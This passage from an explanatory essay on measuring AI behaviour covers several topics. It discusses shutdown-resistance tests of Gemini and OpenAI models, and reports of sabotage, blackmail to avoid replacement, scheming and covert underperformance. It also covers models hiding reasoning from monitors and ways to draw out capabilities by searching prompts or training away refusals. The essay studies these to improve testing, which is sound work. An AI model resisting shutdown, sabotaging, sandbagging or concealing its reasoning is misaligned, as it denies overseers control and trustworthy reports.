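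The new instruction told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took precedence and that it should keep running the command, so that the model would not simply stop. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It also did not directly test the puzzle explanation, since neither change told Gemini that the notice was genuine. A version that said only "the shutdown notice is not part of the task" would have tested that explanation directly.

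Telling a model that shutdown comes first gives it new information about what the user wants, as the stricter prompts in *ImpossibleBench* did, so the rise from 7% to 100% is also not a wording effect in the sense used for benchmarks. The original version was a poor measure of whether a model would defy a clear order to shut down, because it contained no such order.

Comparing two sets of clarified instructions comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. While the DeepMind team was preparing its results, Palisade published a follow-up in which it had also tried to clarify the instructions, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind team ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's prompts, although both sets were meant to tell the model to accept the shutdown. The DeepMind team took this as further evidence that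 models are very sensitive to instructions. It is also a reason not to treat 100% as the rate for clear instructions in general.

In December 2025, BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, published a small independent check from a one-week project. It used Palisade's code and measure, which counts only interference with the shutdown. o4-mini interfered in about 15 of 100 runs when Palisade's warning was in the system prompt (the general instructions a model receives before the user's message). Palisade had found interference in 23.4% of 1,000 runs, and chance could just about explain the difference. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, o4-mini interfered in none of 100 runs.

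BlueDot also notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the warning was in the system prompt than in the user's message. This is some evidence against the view that models were merely unsure which instruction mattered more. Developers usually intend the system prompt to take priority over the user, so putting the warning there should have reduced that uncertainty. Models may give more weight to instructions next to the task, but these results do not show whether that explains the difference.

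### What no failures in 1,000 runs can prove

A model can score 100% and still have a true failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*.

| Test | Runs | Failures | Highest rate still plausible |
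|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's instruction | 1,000 | 0 | about 0.3% |
| o3 or o4-mini, DeepMind's instruction | 500 each | 0 | about 0.6% |
| o4-mini, BlueDot's check | 100 | 0 | about 3% |

A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million runs, which would matter for a widely used agent. The DeepMind team accepted that more runs might turn up some attempts to prevent shutdown. The 0.3% limit also applies only to the exact prompt and set-up tested. More runs would lower it, but they would not show what happens when a user phrases the instruction less carefully.

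### The dispute over what the test shows

The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in this test better than a drive to survive did. Some critics thought the advance warning was already clear enough. One compared the test to a maths quiz where you are told beforehand that someone may try to take your pen and that you should let them, and said it would be strange to hide the pen after that.

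The researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a player reaches for a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, the player may well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game. Gemini had some reason to see the test this way, because the maths was trivially easy and the notice was sudden and dramatic. Each comparison fits part of the results, since Gemini usually obeyed the warning, as the critic expected, but when it did not, its reasoning nearly always mentioned that the test might be a puzzle.

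Other critics accepted the results but thought the explanation did not address the main concern. Staying on is useful for almost any task, so a capable model may work out that it should avoid being switched off. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. On this view, an order to put the shutdown first outweighs the model's reasoning in one situation but leaves the tendency in place. Developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance, so the tendency would show up elsewhere.

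One of the DeepMind researchers agreed that Gemini was trying to complete its task and that a shutdown stood in the way. But he distinguished Gemini from a model that tries to stay on in every situation because training has given it that goal. If a model's goals come mainly from its instructions, developers can also use instructions to add limits. The critic answered that the danger is much the same if a model concludes anew in each task that it should avoid shutdown. They disagree partly about which kind of self-preservation matters, and more episodes of the same test would not settle that.

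In the version with no conflict, all three models complied every time, even though the original instructions did not give shutdown a precedence that could outweigh a wish to stay on. This is evidence against a strong drive to survive for its own sake. It provides little evidence about whether models would resist shutdown to complete a task, because the task was already finished by then.

Nobody had tested whether a general instruction to follow the user's intentions would have stopped the resistance. Both sides expected that it would not, so that result would not show which side was right. The critic saw the expected failure as a sign that the tendency was more than confusion, while the researcher thought the model would still not know what the user intended in such an odd situation.

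A more useful test would give the model a goal through training instead of the prompt. There would then be no second instruction from the user to misunderstand, and the researchers said they would expect more resistance. One commenter pointed to an Anthropic test in which most models used blackmail to avoid replacement even without an assigned goal, although Anthropic could not say how much of this was due to suspicion of the set-up.

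The DeepMind team claimed less than some of its critics suggested. It argued only that the effect of unclear instructions was too strong for this test to measure a mild preference for staying on, and did not rule one out. The team also considered the original behaviour a real risk, since users often give unclear instructions and an agent that misreads them can do harm without any wish to survive.

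### How far to trust stated reasoning

The diagnosis rests partly on what Gemini wrote before it acted, and a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its actions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models relied on a hint in the prompt but mentioned it less than 20% of the time. If Gemini had a tendency to avoid shutdown that never appeared in its reasoning, the team's judge would have missed it. Gemini's frequent mentions of a puzzle are therefore better evidence than its failure to mention survival.

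Even a reason the model gives may not have affected its decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes checking this by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the answer changes. For the shutdown test, a researcher could delete the sentences in which the model suspects a puzzle and let it continue from there. If it still interfered with the shutdown, the suspicion was probably not the cause.

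A model's written reasoning may also be a poorer guide to its easy decisions than to its hard ones. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports research in which written reasoning influenced the answer more when the problem needed more computation. Choosing whether to run a command needs very little computation. The paper also argues that training rewards models for giving reasons that people find acceptable. "I thought it was part of the puzzle" is more acceptable than "I did not want to be switched off", so such training would favour the innocent explanation.

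The method is likely to become less reliable with newer models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

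*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports similar trends and some of their causes. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Further training by trial and error, or on text from other models, can give them more control over what they write. These abilities weaken the inference that something played no part in a model's behavior because its written reasoning does not mention it, though they do not prove that the model is hiding anything.

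Comparing versions of the prompt avoids this weakness, because Gemini's compliance rose from 84% to 100% whether or not its reasoning was accurate. As in a survey pretest, the reasoning is most useful for suggesting what to change, and an experiment can then test whether the change makes a difference. The critics and the DeepMind team disagree about why compliance rose, which the experiment cannot show.

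### When the respondent suspects a test

People often give survey answers that make them look good. Models do something similar on personality questionnaires, appearing more extraverted and less neurotic than they otherwise would, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found this bias in every model it tested and, by varying the number of questions, showed that models could infer they were being evaluated. Paraphrasing the questions and shuffling their order did not remove the bias, so averaging over many wordings would not either.

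The closest equivalent in a test of behaviour is evaluation awareness, which can be a serious obstacle. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model often said it was being tested.

Social desirability usually biases answers in a predictable direction, since most people know which answer looks better. In the shutdown test, a model's awareness of being tested could raise or lower compliance. A model that suspects a puzzle may try to get round the shutdown to show that it can solve it, as Gemini's reasoning suggests. A model that suspects a safety test may comply because that is what the testers hope to see. A tester who knew only that a model was suspicious could not tell whether the measured compliance was too high or too low.

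This also weakens the version in which a newer model was about to replace Gemini. The team added the threat to provoke any survival instinct, and Gemini still complied every time. But they thought it quite plausible that models recognised the test as contrived and did not regard the threat as real. An instruction that stresses the importance of allowing a shutdown, followed by a dramatic threat, may look even more like a safety test than the original did.

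Survey researchers can reduce social desirability bias by offering a choice between answers that look equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this on nine models playing people with known personalities. Ordinary rating scales produced a large bias, while pairs of equally desirable statements reduced it substantially and still recovered most of each personality. The method is hard to apply to a shutdown test because letting the machine shut down plainly looks better than disabling the script.

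Testers can try to make the situation more realistic, or they can change the model's internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which a direct change made a model behave less as if it were in a test and more as it would in ordinary use. Running the clarified shutdown test with and without such a change would show whether Gemini's perfect compliance depended on recognising the test.

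## Alignment tests repeated with reworded prompts

Google DeepMind's researchers rewrote the shutdown test because its result had caused alarm. Researchers don't recheck most tests of model behaviour this way, and many tests use only one wording of each prompt. In 2026, participants in ARENA 8.0, an AI safety training programme, spent five days rewording three such tests to see whether the results would change. Most of their results were too noisy to interpret, partly because the project was small and partly because some rewordings arguably changed the question.

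### Twenty-six rewordings of three tests

The tests covered honesty (MASK), persuasion (APE) and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The first two tests already existed, and the team wrote the third. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reworded each prompt in 26 ways, which the team sorted into tiers, from surface changes such as formatting and typing errors in the lower tiers to changes of tone, sentiment and framing in the higher ones. Some changes came in opposite directions or several strengths.

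The team expected larger models to be less sensitive to these changes, because they should understand a prompt's meaning better. It also expected the higher tiers to have larger effects. It tested 14 models, from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability that combines many benchmarks.

Each model answered every original prompt 20 times and every reworded prompt four times. GPT-4o judged whether the MASK answers were honest and whether the APE answers attempted to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each sycophancy answer a score between 0 and 1. Sonnet was also one of the 14 models tested, so it scored its own answers too.

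To afford all these versions, the team used only seven original prompts: two from MASK, two from APE and three for sycophancy. That still came to about 12,000 answers, which cost roughly $80.

The results supported neither hypothesis. More capable models were not consistently steadier, and the higher tiers did not consistently shift scores further. An effect that appeared in one model or test usually did not appear in others. Many scores were close to 0 or 1, which left little room for rewording to push them further in that direction.

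The clearest pattern was that hypothetical framing, which presents the situation as imaginary, raised sycophancy scores. The increase was smaller in more capable models, although the weak Llama models account for much of that trend. The team acknowledged that it might be picking out one striking result among many. With 26 changes and three tests, about four of the 78 combinations would look statistically significant by chance. But earlier research had found that hypothetical framing can get past models' safeguards, which makes the result more believable.

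The team also compared the shifts under reworded prompts with the noise floor. On the sycophancy test, almost all the models' scores shifted by more than the noise floor. On MASK and APE, most models' did, but the pattern was less clear.

This comparison could exaggerate the effect of wording. An average of four answers varies more than an average of ten or twenty, so the average for a reworded prompt will tend to be further from the baseline even if the wording has no effect. For example, if the team measured the noise floor by splitting the 20 baseline runs in half, chance alone would make the shifts under reworded prompts about 22% larger than the noise floor.

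### What four runs can detect

Suppose a model answers one original MASK prompt dishonestly about half the time. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between 20 baseline runs and four runs of a rewording, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 4) = √0.075 ≈ 0.27

A difference usually needs to be about twice the standard error to stand out from chance, which here means more than roughly 54 percentage points. A rate that starts at 50% can rise or fall by only 50 points, so even a rewording that made the model dishonest in all four runs would not clearly stand out. If wording had no effect on the model's answers, all four answers to a rewording would still match about one time in eight, or for about three of the 26 rewordings.

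Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from running each rewording only four times. Doubling the baseline to 40 runs would reduce the standard error only from 27 points to 26, while running each rewording 20 times would reduce it to 16.

The design was also weak for models with scores near zero. If a rewording raised a model's rate of dishonesty from 0% to 20%, four runs would still show no dishonest answers 41% of the time.

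Finding no difference between wordings for one model is therefore not evidence that the model is robust to rewording. More than half of tests with 20 runs of one wording and four of the other would miss even the 45-point gap that Zhan and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.8.

Combining the data makes an effect easier to detect if a rewording affects every model in the same way. Averaging over 14 models and two original prompts reduces the standard error to about 5 points, so a shared shift of more than 10 points should be visible. The project therefore provides some evidence against large effects that all models share, at least on those prompts. It had little chance of detecting effects that differ in direction between models, like those found in several of the benchmark studies.

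### One scenario with 300 runs per wording

*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, a study by the research group Aithos, used one scenario and far more runs. In the scenario, a model plays a trading agent at a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a stock. Aithos wrote 36 variations and ran each 300 times on seven models. With that many runs, a difference of about 8 percentage points between two wordings is unlikely to be due to chance.

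Four of the models were extremely sensitive. Llama 3.3 70B traded on the tip in 43.0% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. Across all the variations, its highest and lowest rates were 88.7 percentage points apart. Aithos also tested the original wording six times, with 300 runs each time, and found much smaller differences.

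GPT-5, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. When a model has no violations in 300 runs with one wording, its true violation rate for that wording is unlikely to be above about 1%, so these models were robust to Aithos's changes in this scenario. They might have been less consistent in a scenario where the right choice was less obvious.

Some of the rewrites changed more than the phrasing. In the original, a colleague expects a merger announcement but gives no date. In one rewrite the announcement comes "tomorrow", which makes the tip more specific and urgent. The same rewrite renames the agent from Alpha to Gekko, the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. A model that recognises the name might take it as a hint about the role it should play. The company names are a better example of a wording effect, because they give the model no obvious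 reason to act differently.

### Rewording the question or changing the situation

If rewording a prompt leaves the question the same, any effect on the score is measurement error, because it comes from the tester's choice of phrasing. But if the new wording changes the situation described, the effect shows how the model responds to that situation. A tester who confuses the two can mistake an effect of phrasing for evidence of self-preservation, or average out a real response to a threat as noise.

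The ARENA team wanted its rewordings to serve as a control condition, a comparison that helps rule out other explanations of a result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) had criticised the lack of such controls in research on *scheming*, an AI's covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. The paper compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim until he reviewed recordings of its sessions and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

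Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies show only that models sometimes behave imperfectly, which could also result from random variation or a misreading. They also argue that one alarming example is not enough, even when the stakes are high, because it shows only that a behaviour is possible. Researchers need repeated, controlled tests to find out how likely the behaviour is and what causes it.

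A control works only if the researcher knows what differs between the two versions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe how surveys can fail to meet this condition. To test whether people are less willing to attack a democracy, researchers might describe a country that is developing nuclear weapons, then tell half of the respondents that it is a democracy and the other half that it is not. People who read "democracy" are also more likely to picture a European country, so their answers may reflect its location instead of its government.

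For the comparison to be valid, the two versions must leave respondents with the same beliefs about everything except the fact under study. Dafoe and colleagues call this *information equivalence* and write it as:

*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0)

*Z* is the version that a respondent reads, and *B* is what the respondent believes about the background, such as where the country is. Researchers can check the condition by asking respondents what they believe about the background. They can also state some background facts in both versions, but in the experiments this equalised beliefs only about those facts and closely related ones. Telling respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not work.

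Testers of AI models can use the same idea to tell a rewording from a change of situation:

1. List the facts that could reasonably affect the response, such as who is asking, what they want, what they allow, what depends on the answer and whether the situation is real.
2. Show each version of the prompt to a separate, randomly chosen group of people, and ask them about those facts.
3. Give one version to two groups, to see how much the answers differ by chance.
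4. If the answers to two versions differ no more than that, and the groups are large enough to reveal a meaningful difference, treat the change as a rewording. Otherwise, treat it as a change of situation, and check whether beliefs changed only about the fact that the tester meant to change.

The tester should also ask the model the questions, because it may respond to details that people overlook. *Propensity Inference* varied the tag that models had to put around their written reasoning, which most people would consider mere formatting. One tag, "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", is unusually common in published alignment tests, and it had a small effect on the most capable models, possibly because they had learned to associate it with such tests. The model's answers are only a rough guide, as people's answers are in a cognitive pretest.

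### Four changes put to the test

The table shows what this test would probably find for four common changes.

| Change | What readers would newly believe | What a difference in behaviour would show |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Nothing relevant | Measurement error |
| Hypothetical framing | No real person will act on the answer | How the model behaves when nothing is at stake |
| Goal instruction | The user wants the model to pursue this goal, perhaps above all else | Mainly how the model follows instructions |
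| Threat of replacement | Someone plans to replace the model, and perhaps that the scenario is fiction or a test | A response to the threat, mixed with a response to the other beliefs |

A paraphrase that makes a request sound more urgent, or drops a condition, would not belong in the first row. GPT-4o mini wrote the ARENA project's variations, and the team listed their quality among the sources of error it had not yet examined.

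The ARENA team counted hypothetical framing as a change that preserves meaning, but readers would probably disagree. A user might write, "I've left my job to sell candles. Was that a good idea?" If the user has really resigned, false reassurance could cost them their savings. If the message begins "Imagine that I've left my job", nobody has resigned, and the model may reasonably treat the question as a game. A higher sycophancy score under this framing would show how the model treats imaginary cases, not that the score for real requests was wrong. The judge may also have scored willingness to play along as flattery.

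A goal instruction changes the situation more clearly. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes tests with three levels of instruction. The strong version gives the model a goal, such as advancing renewable energy, and adds "Nothing else matters". The weak version only states the goal. The third, which Apollo used in one test, gives no goal. As with the stricter prompts in *ImpossibleBench*, a difference in results between these versions is not a wording effect.

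Apollo Research concluded that scores under the strong instruction are hard to interpret because they mix capability with propensity. It considers only the prompt without a goal a clean measure of propensity. The choice of instruction also affected a comparison between an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the released version. With the weak instruction or none, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one, but with the strong instruction there was no significant difference.

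Summerfield and colleagues criticise studies that compare a model told to underperform with a model told to answer correctly. Such a comparison has a control, but it mostly shows that models follow instructions. To learn what a model does without being told, a tester has to vary something other than the instruction, such as whether the model faces a threat.

### Deleting a threat from the prompt

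Researchers at Google DeepMind studied the effect of such a threat by removing it from the scenario text. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Gemini models in 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage their work or the safeguards around it. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. To find out why, the team built an AI "investigator" that recreates a scenario in a fixed form, deletes or changes parts of the text, and runs it again.

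In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model. The sabotage rate was 6.2% with a sentence that threatened to wipe the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and 0.2% without that sentence. Deleting phrases that described Gemini as a powerful AI agent in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) also reduced sabotage.

The change of 6 percentage points is large in relative terms, though much smaller than the 54 points that the ARENA project needed. *Propensity Inference* recommends measuring such changes in odds, which compare how often something happens with how often it does not. The odds of sabotage fell from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 500, a 33-fold reduction. A fall from 50% to 44% is also 6 points, but it reduces the odds by only about a fifth.

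A test on the scale of the ARENA project would probably have missed this effect. At a sabotage rate of 6.2%, there is a 28% chance of seeing no sabotage in 20 runs and a 77% chance of seeing none in four runs.

Unlike the ARENA project's paraphrases, the deletion removed a fact, so the result could reveal something about Gemini, but it has several possible explanations. Gemini may have responded to the prospect of replacement, or to a dramatic sentence that made the scenario seem like fiction. Lindner and colleagues attribute many cases of misbehaviour in their tests to "overeagerness", which includes excessive role-playing.

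Telling Gemini only that another model would take over the work next month would help separate these explanations, because it would keep the prospect of replacement without the dramatic wording. If sabotage stayed near 6%, the prospect of replacement would probably be enough to cause it. If sabotage fell to nearly zero, the dramatic wording or the loss of the weights would be a better explanation.

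### Controls for a deleted sentence

Deleting any sentence also shortens the prompt and changes the context of the remaining text. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) controls for these effects. Its scenarios describe something a doctor did. One version adds a sentence giving the doctor's motive, and another adds only that he "did this on a Tuesday afternoon". If both sentences change a model's ratings equally, the motive probably did not cause the change. In the Gemini test, a neutral sentence of the same length could replace the threat.

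Summerfield and colleagues suggest changing the cover story instead. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also that another dessert is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as much as between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering probably comes from conflicting instructions and has little to do with survival. A similar control for Gemini would be a spreadsheet that recommends wiping and replacing unrelated software.

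How researchers find a scenario can also distort the result. *Propensity Inference* describes testers who write a scenario with a threat, see no bad behaviour, and keep editing until some appears. When they then remove the threat, the behaviour stops. The edited prompt may contain many details that happen to favour the behaviour, so almost any change could reduce it. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

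The Gemini result is open to this objection because the investigator revised its copy of the scenario until the sabotage recurred reliably. Deleting several harmless sentences one at a time, while keeping the threat, would show how much the sabotage rate falls. Aithos found that all four sensitive models broke the law more often in the original scenario than they did on average in the variations, and a similar process may explain this. Aithos suggests that the original contained hidden cues or that the models had learned from the published study.

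*Propensity Inference*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tried to avoid the problem by testing each edit on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. It then independently varied 12 features, including goals, threats, dates and irrelevant text, across 11 test environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Because the features varied at random, a threat was equally likely to appear with or without a goal instruction, so the study could estimate the effect of each separately.

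Goal instructions and conflicts between the model's goals and people's changed behaviour in the expected direction in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. The effects of threats were less consistent, so the large effect in one Gemini scenario may not apply to other models or situations. Irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's.

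### Comparing the two kinds of effect

Since harmless changes can also affect behaviour, a tester needs to know whether changing the situation has a larger effect than changing the wording. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) makes this comparison for models that play participants in psychology experiments. It measures how closely the models' behaviour matches human results under four designs for the simulated participants, and under three wordings of one of them.

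In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 8.1 points across the four designs and 1.3 points across the three wordings, so the design clearly mattered more. Mistral Nemo's score varied by 3.2 points across the designs and 2.4 across the wordings. On average, four results span a range about a fifth wider than three do, so most or all of the difference between Mistral Nemo's two ranges could be due to chance. A researcher who tried only one wording of each design could have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of design.

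The same comparison would improve the Gemini test. A tester could write ten versions of the prompt with the threat and ten without it, and run each several hundred times. If nearly all the versions with the threat produced more sabotage than those without it, the effect would not depend on the wording of one sentence. If the rates varied as much within each group as between the groups, the fall from 6.2% to 0.2% would be better evidence about that sentence's wording than about how Gemini responds to replacement.

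## Dangerous-capability tests, where the best result counts

Averaging over many versions of a prompt is a sensible way to measure how a model usually behaves, but it can be badly misleading when testers want to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A person who wants that help will not give up after one refusal or poor answer, and needs only one wording that works. Testers therefore usually want the model's best result across all the wordings they try.

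Government testers already search for effective prompts on a large scale. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute who asked a chatbot in various ways for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to try thousands of prompts.

### How an average can hide the danger

Suppose a tester tries five wordings on a large set of tasks, and the model succeeds on 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 60% of them. The mean is 23% and the maximum is 60%. The mean is the expected success rate for someone who picks one of the five wordings at random, but a determined user would look for the most successful wording and keep using it. Other people could then simply copy it.

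Even 60% may be too low, because a user can switch to another wording after each failure. If the five wordings succeed or fail independently on each task, the chance that all five fail is 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.40, or about 22%, so a user who tried them all would succeed on about 78% of the tasks. The figure would stay at 60% if the four weaker wordings worked only on tasks where the best one also worked.

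This strategy depends on recognising a good answer. Someone attacking a computer system often finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. Someone with no training in biology may be unable to tell sound advice from a confident mistake, so five conflicting answers could leave them no better off than one. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in their skill with prompts, their ability to judge the output and their computing resources. Evaluators who report a maximum therefore need to describe the user, because a novice with an afternoon may get far less from a model than a well-funded team with a year.

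Testers don't need to find the best prompt if a simple one already shows that a model has a dangerous ability, because a better prompt could only strengthen that conclusion. A thorough search matters most when the score is reassuringly low, since a weak prompt could be hiding the ability.

### How luck inflates the best score

Picking the highest score creates the opposite error, because some wordings will do better than others by chance. Suppose five wordings all have a true success rate of 20%, and a tester tries each on 20 tasks. The best of the five will score about 31% on average, which overstates the model's true success rate by about half.

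The size of the error depends on how many wordings the tester tries and how many tasks they run with each. In every row of this table, every wording has a true rate of 20%.

| Wordings tried | Tasks per wording | Average score of the best wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 31% |
| 50 | 20 | 42% |
| 5 | 200 | 23% |
| 50 | 200 | 27% |

The excess is roughly:

*c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of tasks per wording, so the square root is the standard error of one score. The multiplier *c* grows slowly with the number of wordings, from about 1.2 for five to 2.2 for fifty.

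This error can also distort comparisons between models. If testers tried five wordings on last year's model and fifty on this year's, with 20 tasks each, the score would rise from 31% to 42% on average even if the two models were equally capable.

Evaluators can remove the luck from the best score by choosing the wording on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. If every wording works 20% of the time, the chosen one will average 20% on the new tasks. If one wording works 60% of the time and the others 20% or less, it will almost always be chosen and will still average 60% on the new tasks.

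After an incomplete search, the score on new tasks is still only a lower limit on the maximum. Luck raises the reported score and an incomplete search lowers it, but a tester has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### How evaluators draw out what a model can do

Trying different wordings is one part of elicitation. Evaluators also give models tools such as a command line, let them write out their reasoning, generate several answers and keep the best, or train them further. The AI Security Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It also warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A prompt that worked best on an older model may therefore lead evaluators to underestimate a new one.

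In guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the target is what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, even if the evaluators have not made all those improvements themselves. METR gives three reasons for this choice:

- someone might steal the model or have legitimate access to it, and then modify it;
- if many people use the model, some of them will try many different approaches;
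- a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while leaving most of the underlying ability intact.

Evaluators who follow the guidelines work on a development set of tasks first and keep a separate test set for the final score. They sort the model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. *Spurious* failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, have little to do with ability and have a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR calls a failure a *trade-off* if the fix might cause trouble elsewhere. For example, a model may run out of time because it checks every step, but telling it to check less could produce more mistakes on other tasks.

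Evaluators try to fix all of these failures on the development set. On the test set, they fix any remaining spurious failures but leave the real ones in the score. METR sets no minimum number of prompts. Evaluators can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and either every other major type of failure or the five most important types.

If a task's instructions are ambiguous and the model scores poorly by following a reasonable reading of them, METR counts this as a bug in the task. The dispute over shutdown tests began with a similar problem, except that the ambiguity made models look worse behaved rather than less capable.

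Fixing failures during the final test brings back some of the luck that the separate test set removes. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of runs, and evaluators rerun half of the failures because they wrongly blame a bug. Those reruns will also succeed 20% of the time, which raises the score to 28%. METR accepts some risk of inflated scores. It warns evaluators not to use their discretion about reruns to lower the score, because a developer could use that discretion to make a model look safe. It also recommends that an outside reviewer read the records of the final test and check how the evaluators classified each failure.

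METR based the guidelines on experience and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them, or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave differently.

### Refusals and "don't know"

Survey researchers have a related problem when they measure what people know, because some people say "don't know" when unsure and others guess. In a draft handbook chapter, *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) report that open questions about political knowledge, which offer no list of answers, gave more valid results when interviewers discouraged "don't know" answers.

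Suppose two people take a ten-question quiz. Both are sure of five answers, have hunches about four more that are right half the time, and have no idea about the last. One answers every question and scores 7 on average. The other says "don't know" to the last five and scores 5. They know the same amount, so the difference measures their willingness to guess. If the interviewer encourages both to guess, both should score about 7.

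The open format matters here because few people will hit on an unlisted answer by chance. With four listed options, someone with no idea will guess correctly a quarter of the time, so encouraging guesses raises scores through luck as well as knowledge. The same is true of AI tests. Drawing on their experience at the AI Security Institute, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice answers are easier to score automatically but give a less complete picture of what a model can do.

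METR's spurious failures include several kinds of answer that resemble "don't know":

| Model's response | Closest survey equivalent | How good the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| Says wrongly that it lacks the ability | "Don't know" from someone who could have answered | Good: encouragement may bring out the answer |
| Does part of the task and suggests that someone else finish | Satisficing | Fair: the result is similar, but fatigue and boredom are not the cause |
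| Refuses on ethical grounds | Declining to answer a sensitive question | Weak: the refusal usually comes from training and may not reflect any uncertainty |

How testers count refusals can matter more than any choice of wording. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 dangerous tasks and succeeds on 30 of the 50 it attempts. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 60% if the tester leaves them out. METR allows evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success, and counting the refusals this way would give 80%. Testers can't tell from any of these figures how well the model would have done on the tasks it refused. A tester who leaves those tasks out assumes that they were as easy for the model as the others, but the model may have refused the most dangerous tasks, which could also be the hardest.

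The best way to find out what a model could do if it didn't refuse is to remove the refusals and run the tasks again. METR expects a small amount of further training to be enough. Survey researchers have no equivalent, because they can't retrain a respondent. The training could also change the model's ability, which testers can check for by comparing the original and retrained models on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

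Whether testers should remove a model's refusals depends on what they want to know. If anyone can download and modify the model, refusals offer little protection, so the relevant score is the one without them. If the model is available only through a company's website, refusals are part of the defence, so testers need to know both what the model could do without them and how much effort it takes to get past them.

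### Ability that a model does not show

A person who says "don't know" reveals that an answer is missing, but a model can give a weak answer that looks like its best effort. Removing refusals would not expose this. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses evidence that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this. Those tasks did not test weapons knowledge, but the evidence weakens the assumption that a model which attempts a task is trying its hardest.

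To test whether an elicitation method would catch hidden ability, researchers can deliberately hide some in a model. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) does this with models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers know how well each model performs with the password, so they can measure how much of that performance a method recovers without it. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only further training recovered it in the models where it was hidden most securely.

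A search that varies only the wording of a prompt can miss an ability completely, no matter how many wordings it tries. METR suggests checking an evaluation procedure by running it on a password-locked model. Finding the locked ability would be encouraging but not conclusive, because an ability hidden for some other reason might respond differently.

### A harmless measure of how much the setup matters

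Evaluators can't publish much detail about their tests of the most dangerous capabilities, but puzzle games show how much a result can depend on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. The software that shows a model each screen and carries out its moves is called a *harness*.

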